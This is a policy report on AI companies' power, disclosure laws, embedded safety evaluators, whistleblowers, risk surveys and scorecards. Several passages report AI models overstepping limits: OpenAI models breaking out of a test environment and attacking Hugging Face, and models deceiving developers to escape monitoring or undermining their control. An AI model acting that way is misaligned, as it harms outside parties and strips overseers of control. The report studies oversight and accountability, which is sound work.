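Anthropic's refusal also brought a private argument about surveillance and autonomous weapons into public view, and the lawsuits made judges examine the government's reasons. Neither effect depended on Anthropic being irreplaceable. This gave voters and legislators a chance to act, but it did not give Anthropic the authority to decide for them.

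Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the best case for the government. He argues that a supplier may criticise the government and decline its business, but creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical system. Unlike Amodei, officials answer to elected leaders. That is a good reason for a company not to approve or veto individual missions. It is a weaker objection to a supplier stating its terms in advance since, as Lin emphasised, the government can reject them and buy elsewhere.

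### Accountable to the government or to the public?

Some evidence suggests that companies and the state are merging into a single, less accountable power. Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI contract permit any lawful use. Officials vetted GPT-5.6's first users under unpublished rules. A company that cooperates may gain contracts and permission to sell, while the government gains technology and a supplier that raises few objections.

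The government's open conflict with Anthropic is evidence that AI companies and the state have not completely merged, as is OpenAI's public objection to the GPT-5.6 restrictions. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of separate interventions without clear rules, which suggests improvisation more than a settled partnership. Companies and officials still have different interests, and courts can rule against either. The danger is greater where companies and officials agree, because neither has a reason to expose the other.

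In those cases, it matters whether a company answers to the government or to the public. Citizens can hold the company to account only through courts, elections and legislators with access to the facts. Government control can make a company more accountable to officials but make the two together harder for citizens to question.

In November, Trump signed an order telling federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress requests information about their government work, and to cooperate with the White House on those requests, according to Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says*. The order gives the president more oversight of contractors, but it could make them less candid with the legislators who oversee the president.

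The Minab strike is a more serious example. The Pentagon knows, or can find out, how its officers used Maven and whether Claude contributed to the choice of target. By 26 November it had not published its findings, so the families of the dead and American voters could not judge whether the officers, Palantir or Anthropic were at all to blame.

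## Who can see inside an AI company: disclosure laws, examiners and whistleblowers

Outsiders can learn about an unreleased AI model if a law requires the company to report on it, if the company lets in outside examiners, or if an employee speaks up. By late 2026 the public had learned more about unreleased models from examiners than from disclosures required by law, although only the laws carry penalties.

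### What the laws require

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law does not cover models trained with less, however capable they are. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from their own internal use of a model. They must also publish a report on each new model they make available to others, but not on models they keep to themselves.

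State officials learn a little more than the public does. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses. The law therefore covers models that are never released. But the company makes the assessment, officials see only the summary, and the law exempts that summary from public records requests.

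Companies must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The theft of a model's parameters or a loss of control over a model counts only if somebody dies or is hurt. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's models apparently injured nobody when they broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, so a duty to report would probably have depended on whether their escape counted as deception.

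New York's RAISE Act became much more like California's SB 53 before it was final. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offenders. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would replace much of it with California's approach. The final Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, omits the ban but covers risks from internal use. It gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

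The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the European AI Office a safety framework and a report on each of their most capable models by the time the model goes on sale. The public may see summaries. Signatories must report a serious security breach, such as the theft of a model's parameters, within five days, even if nobody is hurt.

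The European rules are weakest on unreleased models, because the AI Act applies to models on the European market. Its preamble exempts a model that a company uses only for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. A company that trains a very large model for sale must notify the European Commission early, but one that never intends to sell the model in Europe has little to report. The Code also calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) pointed out, does not specify what this means in practice.

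| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives confidential reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
| Does it cover models never released? | Yes, through summaries | Yes, on California's pattern | Mostly not |
| Time allowed to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
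| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more |

In California, companies may black out trade secrets and anything whose publication would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Only the attorney general can seek fines. A $1 million fine alone would not deter a company with $45 billion in annual revenue from hiding something valuable, because the company takes in that much in about twelve minutes. The maximum European fine for the same company would be $1.35 billion.

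### METR at Anthropic, four assessors at OpenAI

No American law gives outside researchers the right to enter an AI company, but Amodei and Altman promised in September 2026 to admit them voluntarily. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a team from METR "employee-like access". Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

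On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations and gave each a specific task. METR is looking for misbehaviour in a model during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research is investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control, as it explains in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is checking whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, is helping to monitor and debug training.

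Transluce published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes those of the others. They differ from METR's terms at Anthropic on almost every point:

| Clause | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices across the company | One agreed subject for each assessor |
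| Duration of the work | Continuing | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, data and documents, with OpenAI deciding on further requests |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Internal Slack messages, and whatever else OpenAI doesn't approve |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to treat METR like colleagues | Apollo must involve OpenAI before talking in depth to staff it hasn't approved |
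| Findings about unreleased models | METR can publish them | Transluce cannot |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute in public | Confidential information, though assessors can say how its removal affects their conclusions |

OpenAI's announced terms also let the company request delays in publication. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

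Goodfire's role is the least like an examiner's, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought it looked a lot like contract work. He was glad all four projects were going ahead but noted that none of them would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, criticised the lack of access to Slack, where an assessor could see what employees tell one another. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). It also said it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". It has agreed with OpenAI to attempt a fuller assessment in early 2027, but the details are not final.

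Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, objecting that OpenAI can approve the members of some assessment teams and choose which staff they meet. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Transluce's terms describe the approval as a check for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Such a check is reasonable, but the same power would let a company reject an examiner for being too persistent.

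The article also describes how OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate the Hugging Face attack. They had six days on site and so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' reports often missed key details or were wrong or overconfident. More access would not have solved this problem unless the researchers also had more time.

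### What METR found at Anthropic, and what it could not publish

METR had already begun a separate review at Anthropic, which shows how much an outsider can learn with good access. From mid-August to late October, METR studied internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, a broader power than it has under the October arrangement.

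METR published the results in November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

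KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". People who read only the public version could not have discovered this.

The review also revealed more about the models that Anthropic keeps for itself. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the review listed Model 2, which finished training in July, and two successors, the later of which finished in September or October. Staff using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The figure comes from interviews and informal Slack polls, so it deserves the same caution that METR urged about Anthropic's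 earlier staff surveys.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table describing what was missing, but other researchers cannot check the reasoning in full. The public is in effect trusting METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement because METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer.

### Are they like bank examiners?

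Anthropic compared METR's team to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Both groups work inside the institution, see its internal records and get to know its staff. But a US bank examiner can inspect all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and regulators can order the bank to stop a practice, fine it or remove its executives. Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily, and METR can only publish what it finds.

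*Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a post written before the 2026 arrangements, states that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided "meaningful oversight or accountability". Its ability to do more would depend partly on whether governments required companies to give access.

Another difference is the number of staff. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and that a team with an employee's access also has to read as many documents as an employee would. He calls the arrangement a pilot in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, and suggests judging it by whether the team grows as the models improve.

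METR can tell the public what it found, which is an advantage over a bank examiner. Bank examination reports are confidential, so depositors usually learn nothing from them. A bank examiner's legal powers also help only if officials use them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, according to the Federal Reserve's own review.

The European AI Office has powers closer to those of a bank regulator. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents, request access to source code, and evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. But these powers, like the reporting duties, apply to models on the European market, so they largely don't cover models that stay inside a company.

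### Employees who speak up

Employees may already know about problems that examiners don't have the access to find. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI could take back the shares of departing staff who refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Some employees therefore had to choose between giving up their right to speak and losing most of their wealth.

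Altman apologised. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that he later said OpenAI had removed the clauses on silence and on revoking equity that same month. This ended one penalty for speaking out, but a company can still fire an employee who discloses its secrets.

SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Employees need reasonable cause to believe what they report, but they need not prove that the company broke any rule, which matters because much dangerous AI development is legal. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

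SB 53's whistleblower protections have two large gaps. They cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer who discovers a secret project would have to rely on more general laws. They also cover only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company, which leaves out anyone who tells a journalist or an outside examiner.

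The second gap became relevant when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely with outsiders on the Hugging Face investigation. According to Mowshowitz, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. The company may have had good grounds, since even a well-meaning researcher can mishandle confidential material. But other employees may now be more cautious with the assessors, especially since the assessors may have to involve OpenAI before an unapproved employee can tell them much. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, had asked colleagues why OpenAI was still negotiating over small improvements in access after Altman's public promise.

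New York's Act has no comparable section on whistleblowers. Companies that sign the European Code promise not to retaliate against workers who tell the authorities about serious risks. In the US Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley and a bipartisan group introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees nationwide, including those who report a serious danger that is not illegal. Companies could not make employees sign these rights away, and an employee who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay.

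Legal protection works best when many people know the secret. If *n* employees know it and each independently reports it with probability *p*, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 2 per cent, the chance is about 64 per cent if 50 people know and 18 per cent if only ten do. Colleagues influence one another, so the real chances would differ, but a company can still reduce the risk of exposure by confining a project to a small team. Replacing researchers with AI would have the same effect. Better protection for whistleblowers could partly offset this by raising *p*.

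### A secret lead in hacking

Suppose that a large Californian company finishes a model on 1 January that is six months ahead of every competitor's at hacking. Staff start using it at once and the company announces nothing. It takes a month to assess the risks and then includes them in its next quarterly summary:

| Who might learn of the model | When | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who build and test it | By 1 January | The company can keep the team small |
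| Examiners on METR's terms at Anthropic | Probably within weeks | The company may not have admitted any |
| Assessors on OpenAI's terms | During their assignment | Hacking may be outside their agreed subject |
| Californian officials | By about the end of April | The company may decide that the law doesn't cover the risk |
| US government testers | When the company offers them the model | Testing is voluntary |
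| The European AI Office | Before a sale in Europe | The company may never sell it there |
| The public | On release, or after a leak or an examiner's report | The company may do neither, and can redact the report |

In this example, California would receive its summary with only two months of the company's lead left. It might receive nothing useful. SB 53 counts cyberattacks as a catastrophic risk when a model carries them out without meaningful human oversight and a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Someone seeking power would want firm control of the model, and a company whose staff closely supervised the model's hacking could argue that the law did not apply.

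The government testers, who work for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are skilled enough to understand such a model. In 2025 they found two new weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and combined them with another technique into an attack that succeeded about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI had also let CAISI evaluate its models' hacking abilities for more than a year. But under a voluntary agreement, a company could hide a model by not offering it for testing.

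Companies have so far disclosed faster than these laws would require. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview six weeks after staff began using it, and in December Anthropic and OpenAI told the government about the weaknesses in cryptography before telling anyone else. In both cases, the companies wanted defenders to prepare. If a company wanted to exploit its lead instead, an early warning would most likely come from an employee or a resident examiner, and the company decides whether to admit the examiner.

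An official may be able to investigate a company by suing it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents that a voluntary examiner could not demand. But it usually begins after something has gone wrong, and a six-month lead could be over before a court rules.

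### Secrets, cost and goodwill

Companies worry that examiners will carry secrets to competitors. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and evaluators discussed having company staff observe the embedded teams and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. The second measure is reasonable, but having company staff watch every interview would be much more damaging, because employees might not speak freely.

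Publishing secrets is also dangerous. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in METR's review by arguing that details of what was speeding up the company's research would give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His argument is stronger for hiding a training method than for hiding how much faster research has become, since a competitor can do little with a number. Yet METR said the redactions also limited how much detail it could give about its estimates of the speedup.

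One solution is to give the full evidence to someone with authority but no commercial interest. Transluce will send its complete findings to the OpenAI Foundation board's safety committee, which can stop a release. But the Foundation controls OpenAI, so a government agency would be more independent.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is sceptical of relying on private verification at all. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough for an examiner to check, so an examiner's verdict depends heavily on judgement. If the evidence is public, other researchers can challenge that judgement and gradually develop standards, but they can learn little from a conclusion whose basis is secret.

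Cost is a weaker objection. Six examiners cost very little compared with what a frontier company spends on computers, and the main duties in California's law apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Skilled people are scarcer than money. METR spent about 11 weeks reviewing a few questions at one company, and it would need many more staff to cover every frontier developer continuously.

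The examiners' dependence on the companies is harder to fix. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for this work, but in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* it acknowledges using access and computing credits from the companies it evaluates. An evaluator's work loses most of its value without the company's cooperation, so the evaluator has a reason to avoid offending the company even if it isn't paid. But two weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, METR reported that the company's public account had understated its acceleration. This is good evidence that METR will publish unwelcome findings.

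A law could guarantee access and let a regulator choose the examiners, as bank regulators do. Until such a law exists, companies can loosen or tighten the terms for new assessments as they choose. People familiar with the talks said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October Anthropic had apparently become more flexible with some evaluators, though it disputes that the earlier description fitted all its discussions.

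## Measuring the risk: expert surveys, company reports and scorecards

Examiners and whistleblowers can reveal what one company is doing, but not how dangerous corporate power is overall. Researchers have tried to estimate the overall danger by surveying experts, and have compared the answers with large companies' public documents. Other groups publish scorecards of AI companies.

### What 272 experts expected

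*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

Experts judged only the risks they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). If an expert gives level *k* a probability *p*ₖ, the expected severity is

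1*p*₁ + 2*p*₂ + 3*p*₃ + 4*p*₄ + 5*p*₅

They did this once on the assumption that nobody adds new safeguards, and again on the assumption that governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". Power centralisation was among the five most severe risks:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
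| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (an unsafe race) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |

The severity scores are almost identical, but the chances of catastrophe differ. An expert who split the points 53 to 47 between the third and fourth levels would also get a score of 3.47 while ruling out catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is therefore the more useful figure here.

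Experts thought pragmatic efforts would reduce that chance by about 40 per cent for power centralisation, compared with almost 60 per cent for competitive dynamics. One wrote that the organisations developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. Another expected such efforts to address safety but not competition, and antitrust enforcement to move slowly. But the researchers described the second scenario in a single sentence, so experts may have imagined very different policies.

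Every expert also named the three risks that concerned them most. Power centralisation appeared on 23.5 per cent of the lists, second to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 per cent. If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have appeared on 12.5 per cent.

For almost every risk, the experts assigned most of the responsibility to governments and to developers of general-purpose AI. This is awkward for power centralisation, because those organisations are the most likely to gain power.

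### What the 18 per cent includes

The category's full name is "Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", and its definition includes rising inequality. The experts' written comments raised different concerns. One feared that a few AI companies would sell personal data to a government for surveillance, another expected established companies to squeeze out new AI laboratories and wipe out their investors, and a third worried about poor countries falling further behind. The definition also includes any "entities or groups", so the 18 per cent covers the risk of governments gaining too much power, and nobody can work out how much of it concerns companies.

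The threshold for a catastrophe is also low. More than a million deaths would qualify, as would "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in" or a financial loss of $100 billion, less than 0.1 per cent of a year's world output. Experts could therefore have given the same answer whether they expected a bad but temporary crash or permanent tyranny. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that lock-in might be as severe as more than 100 million deaths. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people.

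Some experts may not have applied the threshold as written. The researchers had raised the financial limit from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot test, because some risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year. Yet one expert, commenting on cyberattacks, treated $20 billion a year as the catastrophic level.

The published 95 per cent interval for the chance of catastrophe runs from 12.1 to 24.8 per cent. The researchers calculated it by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the experts' answers and recalculating the average each time. The interval shows how much the average depends on which experts took part, but it does not account for mistakes they all share.

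Only 80 of the 272 respondents claimed expertise in power centralisation. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. The experts disagreed more about risks with no historical record, including this one.

The figure suggests that many specialists take concentrated power seriously and expect it to be hard to prevent. It does not measure existential risk from corporations, and it isn't comparable with Davidson's guess of 10 per cent, which was about coups in the United States over 30 years.

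### None of 200 companies mentioned it

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a second project by the same team, looked for the same 24 risks in companies' public documents. It covered the world's 100 most valuable listed companies in December 2025 and a random 100 of the next 900. The researchers selected 539 documents through searches of the companies' websites and other searches, and included an annual report from every company. A language model picked out passages that acknowledged a risk, and people checked its classifications. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response.

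To estimate the figure for the top 1,000, the researchers counted each of the lower-ranked companies nine times, since each stood for nine. For example, 41 of the top 100 and 16 of the other 100 acknowledged that AI can discriminate unfairly, so the estimate is

(41 + 9 × 16) ÷ 1,000 = 18.5 per cent.

Both counts were zero for power centralisation, but some of the 1,000 companies may still have mentioned it. If 3 per cent of the 900 lower-ranked companies had done so, a random sample of 100 would still miss all of them about 5 per cent of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). That 3 per cent is 27 companies, or 2.7 per cent of the full 1,000, which is the upper end of the researchers' interval.

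Thirty-two per cent of the top 100 companies and an estimated 62 per cent of the top 1,000 did not mention any AI risk. Companies were no more likely to mention the risks that experts considered most severe. Eleven of the 13 developers of general-purpose AI in the top 100 acknowledged discrimination, but none acknowledged power centralisation.

A company's silence about a risk is weak evidence about what it knows or does. Companies mainly report risks to their own finances, but a company's excessive power is a risk to other people. A dominant company might also worry that calling its dominance dangerous would help a competition regulator.

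More importantly, the sample excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly traded in December 2025. Both have acknowledged the danger, OpenAI in its Charter and Anthropic through its chief executive's essays. The zero therefore applies to the largest listed companies, including several major AI developers, but not to the two companies that have said the most about the subject. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 could bring it into a future sample.

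Saeri and colleagues recommend that every large company report on a few common AI risks, and on others depending on its industry and role in AI. They cite British rules that required listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions. Those companies then cut their emissions by about 8 per cent relative to similar European companies. Unlike emissions, however, corporate power has no agreed measure, so a duty to report on it might produce little more than standard phrases unless the rules named specific quantities.

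### Two scorecards of AI companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

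| Company | Overall | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

None of the 37 indicators measures a company's power, for example by its revenue, market share or political spending. A few concern restraints on that power, including the company's legal structure, whistleblower protections and position on safety regulation. The recommendations are more relevant to this risk. The index recommends that OpenAI end its leaders' ability to override its internal Safety Advisory Group, and says it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

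A company can even earn a good safety grade while its power grows. Anthropic ranked first in an index that placed DeepSeek and Mistral, which both publish open-weight models, in the last two spots. Publishing a model may justify a low safety grade, but it also weakens any monopoly on the technology. Mistral complained that the framework did not suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral had also ignored the institute's survey, and engaging with that survey is one of the 37 indicators.

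*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is narrower, giving 13 developers a score out of 100 for how much they disclose about their main models and how they build them. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* cautions that the 2025 edition was the first to change the original indicators. The 2025 edition also added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the lower average does not by itself show that companies scored in both years became more secretive.

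Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* says that seven of the 13 companies wrote their own reports for the index. The index team had to compile the other six, including those for Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses did best. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that they scored about five times as many points as the rest on the stages before a model's release. Perhaps business customers insist on knowing more about what they buy.

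This index doesn't measure power either, because a monopolist that described its business fully would score well. But some of what it tracks would help others measure power, especially how much computing a company uses for training and how many people use its models. Companies are particularly secretive about training data and computing.

The transparency scores rate models that the public can use, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, and largely leave out models that companies keep to themselves. The Future of Life Institute's survey of companies includes three questions about internal deployment, but companies can decline to answer.

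### Four kinds of power and about a dozen researchers

Nobody has a scorecard for power, partly because power takes several forms. The sociologist Michael Mann identifies four sources of power: ideological, economic, military and political. Some researchers now use this model to map how AI could concentrate power. AI could take economic power from workers and military power from soldiers, as in Hadshar's and Davidson's scenarios. Persuasive chatbots and the algorithms that choose what people see could give their owners ideological power. Anyone with one of these kinds of power can try to convert it into political power, for instance by funding candidates.

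The model is useful because the conversion is often difficult. Larks objected to ranking Walmart above Australia, in effect because Walmart had great economic power but almost no military or political power. A company that ranked first in one column and was nearly absent from the other three would be rich but unable to rule anyone. Rapid growth in several columns at once would be more worrying.

Mann's categories describe what kind of power somebody has, but not whether it is secret or permanent, so they complement the three routes. Secret capability, for example, could lead to military power through hacking or to economic power through better products.

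By one rough count in 2026, perhaps a dozen people worked full-time on extreme concentration of power through AI, mostly at Forethought, Formation Research (which has published its own survey of power concentration) and EuroSafeAI. The count would be much higher if it included competition lawyers, election researchers and examiners such as METR's, who all study parts of the problem. In the Delphi study, 80 people claimed expertise in power centralisation, so most of them presumably work mainly on other subjects.

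### Concentration is not yet catastrophe

Even a perfect measure of a company's power would not settle whether the company poses an existential risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that concentrated power does not by itself establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Anyone who claims it will lead to either has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why courts, rivals, voters and other means of correction all fail. The paper adds that spreading powerful AI widely is not automatically safe.

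Their paper distinguishes how much influence people have now over the direction of their civilisation from the probability that they will keep or regain that influence. This resembles the difference between unaccountable power, which may be temporary, and lock-in. Measures of market share or lobbying describe current influence, but an existential risk depends on the probability of keeping or regaining it. Even a long failure to recover influence does not prove that recovery is impossible.

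The same distinction shows how far the Delphi figure is from an existential probability. Sienicki and Sienicki split the total into two parts:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − *Q*) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

where *Q* is the chance that humanity avoids every permanent loss after a catastrophe. They offer no numbers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the 18 per cent is right and that one such catastrophe in 50 leads to permanent loss. The first part is then 0.18 × 0.02, or 0.36 per cent. If the true proportion were one in five, it would be 3.6 per cent. Nobody has data from which to choose between them.

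The second part covers people losing control gradually, without a sudden disaster, as in Hadshar's story of Apex AI. Leaving it out amounts to assuming that this cannot happen. Gradual loss is also the hardest kind to notice, so it is worth measuring regularly.

### What could be tracked

Two measures could help to track each route. Three of the six are times, because secret capability and lock-in are most dangerous when other people cannot react soon enough:

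| Route | What to measure | Warning sign | Who has the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret capability | Time from a model's first internal use until officials learn of it | It gets longer | The company and resident examiners |
| Secret capability | Gap between the best internal and best public models on the same tests | It widens | The company and resident examiners |
| Lock-in | Time rivals and open-weight developers need to match the leader | It gets longer | Anyone who can test the models |
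| Lock-in | Time a government needs to replace its main AI supplier | It exceeds the time it can manage without one | The government |
| Political capture | How often officials adopt a company's position against their own experts' advice | It becomes routine | Officials, legislators and journalists |
| Political capture | Share of the responsible officials with recent or expected income from the industry | It rises | Financial disclosures, where the law requires them |

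Measures of secret capability are the most urgent and the hardest to obtain. Anthropic's August risk report let outsiders compare Model 2 with the company's public models, but Anthropic chose what to publish. If a law required every frontier developer to run the same tests on its best internal model and report the results to an agency, officials could track the gap between internal and public models without learning how the internal ones worked. A dishonest company could still hide a model or make it perform badly on the tests, so examiners would have to verify the reports.

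Dependence on a supplier is easier to express as a ratio: the time needed to replace the supplier divided by the time the customer can manage without it. If a hospital can work for three days without its AI system and needs 60 days to install another, its ratio is 20, and the supplier could demand large concessions in a dispute. A second system on standby might cut the replacement time to one day, which would lower the ratio to 1/3. Market share and share of the world's computing power are also useful measures, but they don't show how quickly a customer could leave.

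Political capture is the hardest to measure, because officials sometimes agree with a company for good reasons. Lobbying and campaign spending are easy to count, but they don't show what the company got in return. Comparing an agency's decisions with the advice of its own experts is a better measure, but it works only while those experts remain independent of the industry.

Researchers could measure accountability in general by counting how often a court, regulator or board makes a leading company do something it opposes, and by recording how long the company takes to comply. A falling count might mean that companies have become too powerful to overrule, or that they have started to behave well. Researchers could tell which by also counting failed attempts to overrule a company.
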